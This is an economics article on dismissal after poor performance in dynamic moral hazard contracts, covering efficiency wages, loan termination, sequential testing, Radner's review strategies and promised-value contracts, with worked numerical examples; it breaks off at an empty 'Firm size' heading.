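# Dismissal after poor performance in dynamic moral hazard contracts

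## Hidden effort, noisy results and the threat of dismissal

Dismissal after poor performance is a standard incentive device in contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how one party can get another to act in its interest without observing what the other does. An employer keeps a sales agent as long as sales hold up and ends the job when they fall too far. A bank keeps lending to a firm that repays and stops when the firm defaults. Sales and repayments depend partly on luck, so such a rule will sometimes end the relationship with someone who did everything right or spare someone who did not. According to Rasmusen's *Further Topics in Moral Hazard* (2005), the idea that high wages strengthen the threat of dismissal already appears in Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations*. Formal models came much later, mostly from the 1980s onward.

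### Principals, agents and what they cannot see

A principal delegates a task to an agent and bears the result, as shareholders do with a chief executive or a landlord with a tenant farmer. In *The Theory of Incentives I*, Laffont and Martimort (2001) trace the incentive problem to two conditions, both of which must hold: the parties want different things, and the agent knows something that the principal does not. An agent who shared the principal's aims would need no incentives, and a principal who saw everything could write the right action into the contract and pay only for that.

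Suppose a homeowner hires a roofer, who may leave out a layer of felt that nobody will ever look at. Economists call this problem moral hazard, or hidden action, because the principal (the homeowner) cannot see what the agent (the roofer) does, even though it affects the result. The roofer may also be bad at roofing, which no contract will change. Such a lasting trait is the agent's type, which Laffont and Martimort class as a problem of hidden knowledge.

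In this literature, shirking means any hidden action that benefits the agent and lowers the expected result, including theft as well as laziness. Rasmusen writes that farmers in Vietnam planted early-ripening rice along the paths through their fields so that the family could harvest it before hired workers walked past and took some.

The principal can see whether the roof leaks, but this is a noisy signal of what the agent did, since a storm can wreck a well-built roof and a badly built one can last through several mild winters.

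### A one-period contract and the agent's rent

Suppose a project succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent works and 0.3 if the agent shirks, and otherwise fails. Working costs the agent the equivalent of 1 unit of money. Both parties are risk-neutral. The agent's outside option, which is the payoff without the relationship, is worth 0. The principal sees only whether the project succeeds, and pays a bonus b if it does and nothing if it fails.

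An agent who works expects 0.8b − 1. An agent who shirks expects 0.3b. Working is the better choice only if

0.8b − 1 ≥ 0.3b, that is, b ≥ 1/(0.8 − 0.3) = 2.

With the bonus at 2, the agent who works earns 1.6 on average and bears a cost of 1, which leaves 0.6. Economists call this surplus over the outside option a rent.

Duke University's *Agency problems* (2025) gives the general form of the two conditions such a contract must meet. The individual rationality constraint requires that the agent do at least as well inside the contract as outside it. The incentive compatibility constraint requires that the agent prefer high effort to low effort, given that pay can depend only on the result. The principal would like to pay just enough to meet the first constraint, but cannot do so here because the smallest bonus that induces work leaves the agent 0.6 better off than staying at home.

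The principal cannot take back the 0.6 because a shirker succeeds three times in ten and collects 2, earning 0.6 on average for no effort. Since the principal cannot tell a lucky shirker from a worker, working has to be at least as attractive as that. If success has probability p with effort and q without it, and effort costs c, the bonus must be c/(p − q) and the rent is qc/(p − q). Both rise steeply as q approaches p, because success is then weaker evidence of effort. Raising q from 0.3 to 0.6, for example, raises the bonus from 2 to 5 and the rent from 0.6 to 3.

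Fines would eliminate the agent's rent. If the principal pays 1.4 after success and collects 0.6 after failure, the gap between the two outcomes is still 2, so the agent still works, but the agent's expected payoff is 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0. Limited liability prevents such fines. Under this rule, the agent's pay cannot fall below zero, usually because the agent has no money to hand over. Lecture notes from NYU Stern recommend asking of every such problem what stops the agent from owning the firm, since an owner bears the whole result and needs no incentives from anyone else. The answer is often lack of capital, which also limits the use of performance bonds, which an agent deposits in advance and forfeits after bad conduct. Rasmusen mentions that contractors on San Francisco's BART subway had to post bonds of 100 percent, but poor workers cannot post similar bonds.

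The rent also affects when the principal pays for effort. If a success is worth X to the principal, effort adds 0.5X to expected output and costs 1, so the two parties together gain from it whenever X exceeds 2. The principal expects 0.8X − 1.6 with effort and 0.3X without it, and so pays for effort only when X exceeds 3.2. When X is between 2 and 3.2, the principal forgoes effort that would produce a joint gain.

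Rasmusen gives a larger example, the Lucky Executive Game. A corporation earns a profit of either 400 or 0. The chance of the high profit is 0.9 if the executive works hard, at a personal cost of 10, and 0.5 otherwise. The executive could get 5 elsewhere. Without limited liability, the corporation could pay the executive 55 after a high profit and take 345 after a low one, which would leave the executive with an expected 5 net of the cost of effort. If pay cannot fall below zero, the cheapest contract that induces hard work pays 25 after a high profit and nothing otherwise. The executive then expects 12.5 net of the cost of effort, more than double the outside option. The corporation still prefers this contract because it expects 337.5 after pay, compared with 195 if it paid only enough to fill the post and got low effort.

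### Why losing the job is a punishment

Rasmusen remarks of that executive's employer that "the worst the principal can do is fire the agent." If the relationship ends after one period anyway, dismissal is little threat, because the agent has no later pay to lose. If the relationship can continue, a dismissed agent loses the future rent. An agent who expects to earn 0.6 more than the outside option next period loses 0.6 when fired, and the principal can impose this loss without collecting any money from the agent. Grochulski and Zhang (2023), in *Termination as an incentive device*, describe the agent's expected future payoff in excess of the outside option as "skin in the game". An agent who expects no such excess has no reason to fear dismissal.

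Dismissal is also practical when a court cannot verify the quality of the agent's work. A bonus clause requires a court to check whether the agent earned the bonus, but often both parties can see that the work was careless while no outsider could establish it. The employer can still end the relationship. *Institutions and Contract Enforcement*, a study of experimental labour markets, treats rents combined with the threat of dismissal as a prominent theoretical remedy for contracts that cannot specify everything the employer wants.

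The size of the punishment depends on where the agent goes next. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) built a theory of unemployment on this point. If a worker fired for shirking could immediately get an equally good job, the threat of firing would deter nobody, so a firm pays above the going wage to give its workers something to lose. When other firms do the same, the wage difference disappears, but the higher wages also reduce the number of jobs, and the prospect of unemployment then deters shirking. Firms for which shirking is unusually costly, for example because it leads to broken machinery, pay identical workers more than other firms.

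Similarly, a borrower who fears exclusion from future loans has a reason to repay. But *The Threat of Exclusion and Implicit Contracting* points out that this threat can fail where creditors have little legal protection, because borrowers may keep the money, invest it and live on the income without needing another loan.

In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, firms fire workers whom they catch shirking, so workers who do their jobs don't risk being fired. A principal who sees only results cannot tell who shirked, because some of the people who fail will have worked.

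### Stiglitz and Weiss on the threat to stop lending

In *Incentive effects of terminations*, Stiglitz and Weiss (1983) use the threat of refusing a second loan as the incentive in a two-period model. A borrower receives a loan and then picks an investment project whose riskiness the lender cannot see. All borrowers are alike, so the lender has nothing to learn about their types. At the end of the first period, the lender sees whether the borrower has repaid. Risky projects fail more often, so a default is a noisy signal that the borrower chose one, and the lender can make the second loan depend on repayment.

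Limited liability tempts the borrower to gamble, because the borrower keeps what is left after repayment when a project succeeds and the lender bears the loss when it fails. A higher interest rate strengthens this temptation because it takes most of the modest profit on a safe project.

A numerical example, not taken from the paper, shows how the threat works. A loan of 1 finances either a safe project, which returns 1.5 with probability 0.9, or a gamble, which returns 1.75 with probability 0.5. If the project fails, it returns nothing and the borrower repays nothing.

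- If the lender asks for 1.25 back and there is no second loan, the safe project is worth 0.9 × (1.5 − 1.25) = 0.225 to the borrower and the gamble 0.5 × (1.75 − 1.25) = 0.25. The borrower gambles. The lender recovers only 0.625 on average.
- Now the lender promises a second loan, with only 1.15 to repay, to those who repaid the first. At that price the safe project is the better choice, 0.315 against 0.30, so access to the second loan is worth 0.315.
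- Over both periods, playing safe with the first loan brings 0.225 + 0.9 × 0.315, about 0.51, and gambling with it brings 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.315, about 0.41. The borrower plays safe.

Stiglitz and Weiss showed that competition among lenders can lead them to charge borrowers a high rate at first. Borrowers who repay then get a low rate, and those who default pay more or get no loan. Other equilibria may exist in which some lenders do not punish a default. Stiglitz and Weiss (1987) later summarized the result in *Macro-Economic Equilibrium and Credit Rationing*, writing that a bank's commitment to cut off borrowers who performed badly has positive incentive effects.

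The threat of dismissal depends on commitment, the principal's ability to bind itself to a rule that it may later wish to break. In the figures above, one careful borrower in ten defaults through bad luck. When the time comes to refuse a defaulter the second loan, the lender would do better to lend, because the defaulter is the same sort of borrower as everyone else, would choose the safe project at 1.15, and would repay 1.035 on average for each 1 lent. The borrower would also prefer to continue. But if borrowers foresee that the lender will relent, they gamble with the first loan.

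Stiglitz and Weiss base the lender's commitment on reputation. A lender that carries out the threat today, against its short-run interest, keeps the threat credible for later borrowers. This is plausible, but they apply it unevenly. Their lenders can commit to refusing a loan that both sides want but not to leaving the second-period interest rate alone, and it is not obvious why reputation should support only the first promise. An unlucky borrower may also face worse terms than people whose projects are plainly inferior.

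### Dismissal to motivate and dismissal to select

A principal may also dismiss an agent because bad results suggest the agent is no good at the job. Grochulski and Zhang leave this separate reason out of their model, which isolates moral hazard. They note that actual terminations can also follow from what a firm has learned about the agent's type, or from a lasting deterioration in the match between firm and agent.

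Under pure moral hazard, all agents are alike, and the purpose of dismissal is to motivate them. False dismissal then means dismissing an agent who worked, and false retention means keeping one who shirked. In the one-period example, if the principal keeps the agent after a success and dismisses the agent after a failure, an agent who works loses the job with probability 0.2 and one who shirks loses it with probability 0.7. This difference motivates the agent to work.

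If the threat of dismissal is effective, every agent works, so every dismissal is a false dismissal, and the principal knows this when dismissing. False retention never happens because nobody shirks, but the 0.3 chance that a shirker would be retained still matters, since a higher chance would weaken the threat.

When ability is hidden, the principal uses dismissal to select able agents. False dismissal means letting an able agent go, and false retention means keeping a less able one. Suppose every agent works, half of all agents are able and succeed with probability 0.8, and the other half succeed with probability 0.3. After a single failure, the probability that the agent is able falls from one half to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.7), or about 22 percent. A new agent is able with probability one half, so a principal who can replace the agent cheaply will want to do so even without having committed to it.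 Still, about 22 percent of the agents dismissed after one failure will be able.

One failure leads to dismissal in both cases, but for different reasons. When ability is hidden, a principal who dismisses an able agent has drawn a wrong conclusion from thin evidence, and more evidence would help to correct it. Under pure moral hazard, a principal who dismisses a hard worker has not misjudged the agent, but carries out the dismissal because sparing the unlucky would also spare anyone who shirked. Only when ability is hidden is there reason to expect the successor to do better, on average, than the dismissed agent would have done.

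## How often a performance threshold errs

Dismissing an agent after a single failure is harsh. Most principals let results accumulate and dismiss an agent only when the total looks bad, such as when a sales agent closes fewer than 55 of 100 deals. A longer record makes mistakes rarer, but an agent who knows the cutoff can adjust to it.

### One cutoff, two errors

Suppose an agent handles a series of similar tasks. Each task succeeds with probability 0.6 if the agent works and 0.5 if the agent shirks, whatever happened on the others. The principal counts the successes and dismisses the agent if the count falls below a cutoff roughly midway between what a worker and a shirker would be expected to achieve. The normal approximation to the binomial distribution gives these error rates:

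| Tasks | Dismiss below | Worker's average | Shirker's average | False dismissal | False retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14 | 15 | 12.5 | 27% | 34% |
| 100 | 55 | 60 | 50 | 13% | 18% |
| 400 | 220 | 240 | 200 | 2% | 3% |

The errors shrink with more tasks because the average gap between a worker's and a shirker's number of successes grows faster than the standard deviation, which measures how far luck typically moves that number. Over 25 tasks, the gap is 2.5 successes and the standard deviation is about 2.5. Over 400 tasks, the gap is 40 and the standard deviation is about 10.

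For a fixed number of tasks, moving the cutoff reduces one error but increases the other. With 100 tasks, a principal who dismisses everyone scoring below 50 dismisses fewer than 2% of workers but keeps 54% of shirkers. Raising the cutoff to 60 reduces the share of shirkers kept to 3% but increases the share of workers dismissed to 46%.

Analyzing the same record in a more sophisticated way would not help either. A worker is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as likely as a shirker to produce a success, and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 times as likely to produce a failure. Multiplying these ratios over the whole record gives the likelihood ratio, which depends only on the number of successes and not on their order. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test on the same data can have a lower rate of one error than a likelihood-ratio cutoff without having a higher rate of the other.

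The principal therefore needs more results or more informative ones. If shirking lowered the success rate to 0.4 instead of 0.5, a cutoff of 50 successes in 100 tasks would give a false dismissal rate of about 2% and a false retention rate of about 3%, the same as 400 tasks gave before. Doubling the gap in success rates between working and shirking reduces errors about as much as quadrupling the number of tasks.

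Real performance data often have many dimensions. Call centres, for example, use software to analyse the tone and content of conversations with customers. *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology* (Li and Yang, 2018) studies how a firm should condense such data into ratings when finer ratings cost more. With one agent who chooses between high and low effort, the best system again ranks the data by likelihood ratio and divides them at cutoffs. A firm that pays less for data processing can afford more grades, but a rating cannot contain more information about effort than the data behind it.

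The principal also can't work out from the error rates above alone what share of the dismissed agents shirked. Suppose 90 out of 100 agents work and the principal uses the cutoff of 55 in 100. About 12 workers and 8 shirkers lose their jobs, so roughly 59% of the dismissals are false, even though only 13% of workers are dismissed.

### Wald's sequential test

A principal who always waits for 100 or 400 results wastes time on obvious cases. In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, Wald (1945) instead has the investigator choose the acceptable risk of each wrong decision, then collect results until the evidence is strong enough to decide.

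The principal updates the likelihood ratio after each task and compares it with two boundaries. If a is the acceptable rate of false dismissal and b the acceptable rate of false retention, the rule is:

- keep the agent if the ratio reaches (1 − a)/b;
- dismiss the agent if it falls to a/(1 − b);
- otherwise, observe another task.

With both risks at 5%, the boundaries are 19 and 1/19. The principal keeps observing while the number of successes stays within about 7.3 of 55% of the tasks so far. An agent who starts with 17 straight successes passes, and one who starts with 14 straight failures is dismissed.

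The test ends when the logarithm of the ratio, which starts at 0, reaches about 2.94 or −2.94. Each of a worker's tasks raises the logarithm by 0.0201 on average. A worker ends at the upper boundary 95% of the time and at the lower one 5% of the time, so the average end point is 0.9 × 2.94 = 2.65, and the test takes an average of 2.65/0.0201, or about 132 tasks. The average for a shirker is about 130. Both averages ignore the small amount by which the last result overshoots a boundary. A fixed-length test with the same 5% errors needs about 265 tasks.

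Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average than the sequential test, whether the agent is a worker or a shirker. The guarantee does not cover agents whose success rates fall between the two. The course notebook *Wald's SPRT for p in iid Bernoulli trials* notes that for these agents the sequential test can take longer than a fixed-length one. If both error rates are 5%, the sequential test needs about 213 tasks on average for an agent who succeeds 55% of the time, which is still fewer than the 265 needed by the fixed-length test. If both error rates are 0.1%, it needs about 1,170 for the same agent, compared with about 940 for the fixed-length test.

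Wald's test assumes a constant success rate, but an agent can work until the test is over and then stop. If the principal responds by starting a new test each time the agent passes, even an agent who always works has a 5% chance of being dismissed in each round, and more than half of such agents will have lost their jobs after 14 rounds.

### Radner's review strategies

In *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship* (1981), Roy Radner asked how a principal could use a long record to motivate an agent who knows about the test. He considered a relationship of fixed length without discounting. If it lasts long enough, the parties can come close to an efficient arrangement, in which neither can be made better off without hurting the other. The result relies on approximate equilibria, in which a party might still gain a little by deviating.

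*Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* (Radner 1985) removed both restrictions. The relationship has no end date, the parties discount the future, and neither can gain by deviating. The agent dislikes risk and the principal does not, so the efficient arrangement pays the agent a constant wage and leaves the risk with the principal. In a single period that wage would induce no effort, so the parties have to tie pay to results, and both do worse than they could.

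In the repeated relationship, the principal follows what Radner calls a review strategy:

1. For R periods, the principal pays the constant wage whatever happens.
2. The principal then totals the successes. The quota is Râ − B, where â is the success rate under efficient effort and B is a margin for bad luck.
3. If the agent meets the quota, a new review begins with a clean slate.
4. If the agent misses it, the parties use the inferior one-period contract for M periods and then start a new review.

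Radner's principal does not fire anyone, because the penalty is temporary. Dismissal is the extreme case in which the penalty never ends. The principal also does not need to commit in advance. If the principal stops paying the constant wage during a review, the agent acts only in their own short-run interest for long enough to make the breach unprofitable.

The margin B has to be large enough to protect an unlucky worker and small enough to limit shirking. Radner lets it grow faster than the square root of R, the rate at which noise grows, but more slowly than R. If â = 0.6 and B = 0.2 × R^0.75, the margin in a review of 100 tasks is 6.3 successes, or 1.3 standard deviations, and a worker who doesn't shirk fails about one review in ten. In a review of 10,000 tasks, the margin is 200 successes, or more than four standard deviations, and the same worker almost never fails. Yet 200 successes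 are only 2% of the tasks, so a worker who passes can't have fallen far short of the efficient total.

Patience allows the principal to use such long reviews. If the agent fails a review with probability φ, the parties spend an average of φM periods in the penalty phase for every R periods under review, and a very patient agent's average payoff weights the two phases in that proportion. Radner sets M in proportion to R, so the share of time spent in penalties approaches zero as φ does. He shows that, for any positive shortfall from the efficient payoffs, sufficiently patient parties have an equilibrium in review strategies that comes at least that close.

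### Slacking in the middle of a review

Review strategies still leave some slack because the agent can see the count. Suppose the agent must reach 55 successes in 100 tasks and has finished 75 of them. The chance of passing depends on the record so far and on what the agent does for the last 25 tasks:

| Successes so far | Still needed | Chance of passing if the agent works | Chance if the agent shirks |
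|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 45 | 10 | 99% | 89% |
| 40 | 15 | 59% | 21% |
| 33 | 22 | 0.2% | under 0.01% |

Effort matters most for the agent with 40 successes, who is slightly behind. It matters less for the agent with 50, who is likely to pass without it, and the agent with 33, who is unlikely to pass even with it. For the agent with 45, exactly the number expected from a worker, 25 tasks of effort raise the chance of passing by only ten percentage points. Effort no longer affects the review after the 55th success, which an agent who works throughout reaches after about 92 tasks on average.

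Radner recognized both problems, and he did not claim that review strategies are the best available equilibria for parties with a given degree of patience. He suggested giving the agent a share of the proceeds from successes above the quota to discourage coasting, and making the penalty longer the further the agent falls short to discourage giving up. Both changes seem likely to help, but Radner did not know whether they would make the arrangement the best possible.

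When an agent is ahead, the principal is also tempted to end the review early and refuse to pay for tasks on which the agent will make little effort. The agent's threat to retaliate is meant to prevent this.

### Bankruptcy schemes

Resetting an agent's record after every review wastes information, since an agent with an excellent record starts the next review no better placed than one who barely passed. Dutta and Radner (1994), in *Optimal Principal Agent Contracts for a Class of Incentive Schemes*, study contracts that keep a running total instead. The agent receives a constant wage and must maintain a specified rate of profit. An agent who falls behind this rate keeps the job until the cumulative shortfall exceeds a set maximum, much as a firm with limited reserves can absorb losses until it goes bankrupt.

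In the running example, suppose the agent is dismissed once total successes fall more than D below a target of 0.55 per task. A worker exceeds the target by 0.05 successes per task on average, and a shirker falls short of it by the same amount. The chance that a worker is ever dismissed is at most about e^(−0.405D). With D = 7.4, that limit is 5% over an unlimited career, while a shirker lasts about 150 tasks on average. The dismissal boundary is almost the same as the lower boundary in Wald's test, but there is no upper boundary at which observation stops.

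A worker's risk of dismissal accumulates over repeated tests, but the worker's surplus also tends to grow, which solves this problem by making dismissal less and less likely. However, a large surplus also makes it safe to slack for a while, because the worker can draw it down and start working again when the dismissal threshold comes close. *Bankruptcy and Expected Utility Maximization* (Dutta, 1991) analyses the general form of this choice, in which a person facing ruin weighs present enjoyment against the prospect of survival.

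The principal's loss from such slack is limited, because any agent who still has the job after n tasks must have produced at least 0.55n − D successes. Over a long career, the agent's average therefore cannot be much below 0.55. The principal can get closer to 0.6 by raising the required rate, but a worker then gets ahead of the target more slowly and needs a larger allowance D for bad luck. At a required rate of 0.59, keeping the worker's lifetime risk of dismissal at 5% requires an allowance of about 36 successes, and a shirker keeps the job for about 400 tasks.

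Patient parties can tolerate the large allowance, because a shortfall of 36 successes is small compared with the thousands of tasks they expect the relationship to last. A patient agent also has more reason to protect the job. Dutta and Radner characterize the best contracts within this class and how quickly those contracts approach efficiency.

Cho (1995), in *On the complexity of repeated principal agent games*, considers strategies that reduce the entire history to a linear score and choose an action by comparing that score with a single threshold. Without discounting, these strategies virtually recover the folk theorem, the general result that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that leaves each of them better off than they could ensure on their own.

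### Pooling signals and withholding results

Radner noted that patience does not help in every repeated relationship. In some partnerships, where the shared result depends on several people's actions, equilibrium payoffs can stay well below the efficient level for any positive discount rate. A bad result may not reveal which partner shirked, so punishing it can hurt everyone, and the small losses from punishing unlucky results add up.

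Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, compare three changes to a repeated partnership: a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions, and a shorter delay before the partners learn the accumulated results. If the partners could observe each other perfectly, all three would have the same effect. When results are noisy, a lower interest rate always makes more cooperation possible, but if the interest rate is already small, shorter periods and quicker feedback make less cooperation possible.

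Suppose a single agent's effort costs c per task and, as before, raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.6. Without discounting, the principal must set the penalty for each failure to at least c/(0.6 − 0.5) = 10c to motivate effort, the same formula as for the one-period bonus. An agent who exerts effort still fails 40% of the time and, at this minimum penalty, loses an average of 4c per task through bad luck.

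Now the principal reports results only after two tasks and imposes a penalty only if both failed. Effort on one task affects whether the penalty is imposed only if the other task fails, which happens 40% of the time if the agent works on it. The penalty must therefore rise to 10c/0.4 = 25c. An agent who works on both tasks incurs it with probability 0.16 and again loses 4c on average, but now over two tasks. With T tasks in the block, the expected loss stays at 4c, or 4c/T per task, because the same threat motivates effort on every task.

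The agent must not learn the results along the way. An agent who hears that the first task succeeded no longer risks a penalty and has no reason to work on the second. Agents coast in Radner's reviews for the same reason.

Punishing the agent only when every task in a block fails requires very large penalties as the block grows. Reducing the loss to about 0.3c per task takes a block of 13 tasks and a penalty of nearly 600,000c. A cutoff on total successes requires a much smaller penalty. With 100 tasks, a cutoff of 55 and results withheld until the end, effort on a given task affects whether the agent is punished only if the other 99 tasks produce exactly 54 successes. The probability of this is about 4.4%, so a penalty of about 230c is enough, and the average loss is 0.3c per task. With 400 tasks and a cutoff of 220, the loss falls to 0.1c per task, but the penalty rises to about 2,100c.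 Longer blocks therefore reduce the loss from punishing bad luck but require a larger penalty, which is easier to impose on a patient agent, who has more future income to lose.

### How discounting limits long reviews

Discounting weakens a long review in two ways. During the first tasks, the agent gives little weight to a penalty that comes much later, and even losing all future earnings from the job may not be a large enough penalty. Suppose the agent values a payoff one task later at δ = 0.99 of its present value. A loss after 100 tasks then counts for about 37% of its size, and a loss after 400 tasks for less than 2%. For the 100-task review above, a penalty that has to be worth 230c at the first task must be worth more than 600c when it arrives. If the agent earns a rent of g per task, a dismissed agent loses at most g/(1 − δ) = 100g, so the threat of dismissal is strong enough only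 if the rent exceeds six times the cost of effort.

With δ = 0.999, the same review requires a rent of only about a quarter of the cost of effort. The 400-task review results in far fewer mistakes but still requires a rent of about three times that cost. A principal with an impatient agent must therefore either use shorter reviews and accept more false dismissals, or pay the agent much more.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, examine how quickly the remaining inefficiency disappears as δ approaches 1. They find that the best review length grows in proportion to 1/(1 − δ). With finitely many actions and results that everyone sees, the inefficiency shrinks in proportion to the square root of 1 − δ, so a hundredfold fall in 1 − δ reduces the inefficiency only tenfold.

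They also find that withholding results helps little when the parties are patient. It can speed up the approach to efficiency by a factor that grows no faster than the square root of −log(1 − δ), which rises only from about 2.1 at δ = 0.99 to 3.7 at δ = 0.999999. In standard principal-agent models with smoothly varying effort and pay, even this gain disappears to a first approximation. Pooling results makes the evidence more precise, but it also requires larger rewards and punishments, which almost cancel the advantage.

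This finding differs from the large benefit of delay in partnerships because the two findings rest on different assumptions. Sugaya and Wolitzky assume that results help to distinguish one party's deviation from another's. The parties can then provide incentives by shifting future gains between them, without destroying value for everyone. In the setting of Pearce and colleagues, the partners cannot do this, and withholding results makes efficiency attainable.

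All of these results concern very patient parties, who can get close to efficiency with fairly crude rules. Sannikov (2007), in *A Continuous-Time Version of the Principal-Agent Problem*, argues that we can learn little from this limiting case about how an agent's pay and effort change over a career. For an agent with a given discount rate, Sannikov's optimal contract uses the agent's expected future payoff under the contract, called promised value, instead of the count of successes.

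## Promised future pay as a running score

After 20 tasks, an agent may have any of 2²⁰, or about a million, different records of success and failure. A contract could set a separate wage for each record and specify which records lead to dismissal, so the best contract for a long relationship is very hard to find by direct search. Radner's reviews don't require this search because the form of the rule is fixed in advance. Spear and Srivastava (1987), in *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting*, showed that the best contract can be solved for if the principal replaces the whole record with one number, the agent's promised value.

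### One number in place of the history

Suppose two records both leave the agent with a promised value of 3, but the contract continues differently after each. If one continuation is more profitable for the principal, the principal can use it after both records. The agent still gets 3 either way, and their earlier incentives don't change because those depended only on what each success or failure would be worth. The principal therefore loses nothing by letting pay, effort and dismissal depend only on the promised value.

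This argument assumes that the agent's past actions have no lasting hidden effects. If shirking today also lowered the chance of success tomorrow, an agent who had shirked would value the same contract differently from one who had worked. The principal would then need to track more than one number.

Spear and Srivastava allow many levels of output and effort. The version here has only success and failure, and a risk-neutral agent. The agent begins a period with promised value w. The contract sets pay of b₁ after a success and b₀ after a failure, and promised values of w₁ and w₀ for the next period. As in the one-period example, success has probability p with effort and q without it, and effort costs c. Both parties value a payoff next period at δ times the same payoff now.

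The promise-keeping constraint requires the contract to deliver what the principal owes:

w = p(b₁ + δw₁) + (1 − p)(b₀ + δw₀) − c.

The incentive constraint requires success to be worth enough more than failure, counting both pay and promises:

(p − q)[(b₁ + δw₁) − (b₀ + δw₀)] ≥ c.

Pay cannot be negative, and neither can the promised values, since an agent with an outside option of 0 would leave. If a success yields X and running the project costs K per period, the principal's best expected profit V(w) from an agent who stays and works is

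V(w) = max { p[X − b₁ + δV(w₁)] + (1 − p)[−b₀ + δV(w₀)] − K },

where the principal chooses b₁, b₀, w₁ and w₀ subject to the constraints. The principal can also end the relationship, which yields no further profit. V appears on both sides of the equation, so each period becomes a one-period problem in which promises serve as a second currency. If the relationship has a final period, the principal can solve that period first and work backward.

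Lambert's slides on the article *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting* describe how the promised value changes when the agent dislikes risk. A better result raises both current pay and the promised value. The principal divides the reward between them so that one more unit of utility for the agent costs the same now as later. Each promised value also has an output level that leaves it unchanged. A little more effort would not change the likelihood of that output, so observing it gives the principal no reason to raise or lower the promise.

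### Dismissal over two periods

Suppose the one-period example lasts two periods, without discounting. A success yields 4, and running the project costs 1.3 per period whether or not it succeeds. As before, the agent succeeds with probability 0.8 by working and 0.3 by shirking, and effort costs 1. With a bonus of 2 for success, the principal expects 3.2 − 1.3 − 1.6 = 0.30 per period and the agent expects 0.60.

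The principal could offer this contract twice, or dismiss the agent after a failure in the first period without hiring a replacement.

| | Keep after a first failure | Dismiss after a first failure |
|---|---|---|
| First bonus | 2 | 1.4 |
| Second bonus | 2 | 2 |
| Principal's profit | 0.60 | 1.02 |
| Agent's payoff | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Joint surplus | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Chance that a worker loses the job | 0% | 20% |

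Under the threat of dismissal, an agent who succeeds in the first period gets both the bonus and a second period worth 0.6. Together they must be worth 2, so the bonus can fall to 1.4.

The principal saves 0.6 whenever the first period succeeds, or 0.48 on average, but loses the second period's profit of 0.30 one time in five, an average loss of only 0.06. The agent loses the same 0.48 in bonuses and a one-in-five chance of the second period's rent, worth 0.12. Joint surplus falls by 0.18 because one time in five the second period, which would have produced 0.90 for the two parties together, does not happen. The principal gains because the contract reduces the agent's rent by more than the surplus.

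All the agents in this example work, but one in five loses the job. The principal cannot keep an unlucky agent and withhold only the rent, because getting the agent to work in the last period always requires a bonus of 2. Without the bonus, the agent would shirk and the project would bring in 1.2 on average, less than it costs to run. An agent with savings could pay a fine of 0.6 after a first failure and keep the job. The principal would then earn 1.20, the agent would still get 0.60, and no joint surplus would be lost.

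If a success yields 10 instead of 4, the principal prefers to keep the agent after a failure. Each period of work now earns the principal 5.1, so dismissal after a failure costs 1.02 on average and saves 0.48 in bonuses. Total profit is 10.20 without dismissal and 9.66 with it. The saving depends on the agent's rent, which has not changed, while the cost of stopping rises with the value of the project. The two contracts earn the same profit when a success is worth about 6.6. At a value of 10, the project would be profitable even if the agent shirked, so the principal could also keep the agent after a failure without offering a second bonus. That would earn 10.00, which is still less than the profit from paying the full bonus in both periods.

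### Holding pay back

In the two-period contract, it makes no difference whether the principal pays the 1.4 after a first success or adds it to the agent's pay at the end. In a longer relationship, delay helps the principal. If the principal pays nothing until the end, the two constraints require the promised value to rise by 1.4 after a success and fall by 0.6 after a failure. The gap of 2 motivates effort, and the average increase of 1 repays the agent for it.

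In a three-period contract, an agent's promised value starts at 0.6. If the agent fails in the first period, it falls to 0 and the agent loses the job. If the agent succeeds, it rises to 2.0, so a failure in the second period only lowers it to 1.4 and the agent stays. If the principal had paid out 1.4 right after the first success, the promised value would have returned to 0.6, and the same failure would have led to dismissal. Delaying the pay reduces the agent's chance of losing the job before the last period from 36% to 20%. It also raises the principal's profit from about 1.60 to 1.74, while the agent expects 0.60 either way.

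The promised value therefore acts as a running score. The agent needs a score of at least 0.6 to keep working, because a lower score could not cover the loss from another failure. In this example, the dismissal threshold equals the one-period rent.

Unlike in the running total in *Optimal Principal Agent Contracts for a Class of Incentive Schemes*, the cost of effort and the odds of success, rather than the principal, determine the size of each step in this score. The agent works in every period, so the score isn't an estimate of effort.

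### Too poor to punish, too expensive to motivate

In Spear and Srivastava's model, the firm and the agent stay together forever. Spear and Wang (2005), in *When to Fire a CEO*, let the firm end the contract and look for a replacement in an outside labour market. They find that the firm ends the contract when the agent becomes too poor to punish effectively, which can happen after bad results, or too expensive to motivate, which can happen after good results.

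"Poor" here means that the agent has little future pay left to lose. Since pay cannot fall below zero, a firm that has already promised the agent almost nothing cannot threaten to cut that promise by much. Replacing the agent gives the firm someone with more future pay to lose.

Termination at the top of the scale can occur only if the agent values extra money less as income rises. Suppose the agent's utility is the square root of consumption and effort lowers it by one unit. An agent who would otherwise consume 1 needs 4 to be equally well off when working, so the effort costs the firm 3. An agent who would otherwise consume 100 needs 121, so the same effort costs 21. If effort adds 15 to output, the firm should pay the first agent to work but not the second. An agent reaches the second position by succeeding, because each success raises the promised value.

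The agent in the two-period example values each unit of money equally and never becomes too expensive in this way.

Wang (2005), in *Termination of Dynamic Contracts in an Equilibrium Labor Market Model*, treats the second case as retirement, which seems more natural than saying that a firm fires a chief executive for doing well. Workers who leave a firm in this model can look for another job, which Spear and Wang did not allow. Those who leave after bad results get no further payments and are worse off than the people who replace them. Those who leave after good results receive a constant payment and never return to the labour market, since every other firm would also find them too expensive. They leave voluntarily because doing so does not reduce their expected utility.

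In Wang's model, unlike Shapiro and Stiglitz's, firms fire workers who have not shirked, even though all workers have the same ability and all jobs use the same technology. A firm dismisses such a worker when the future pay it has promised, based on the worker's earlier results, makes that worker too costly to motivate.

### Firm size

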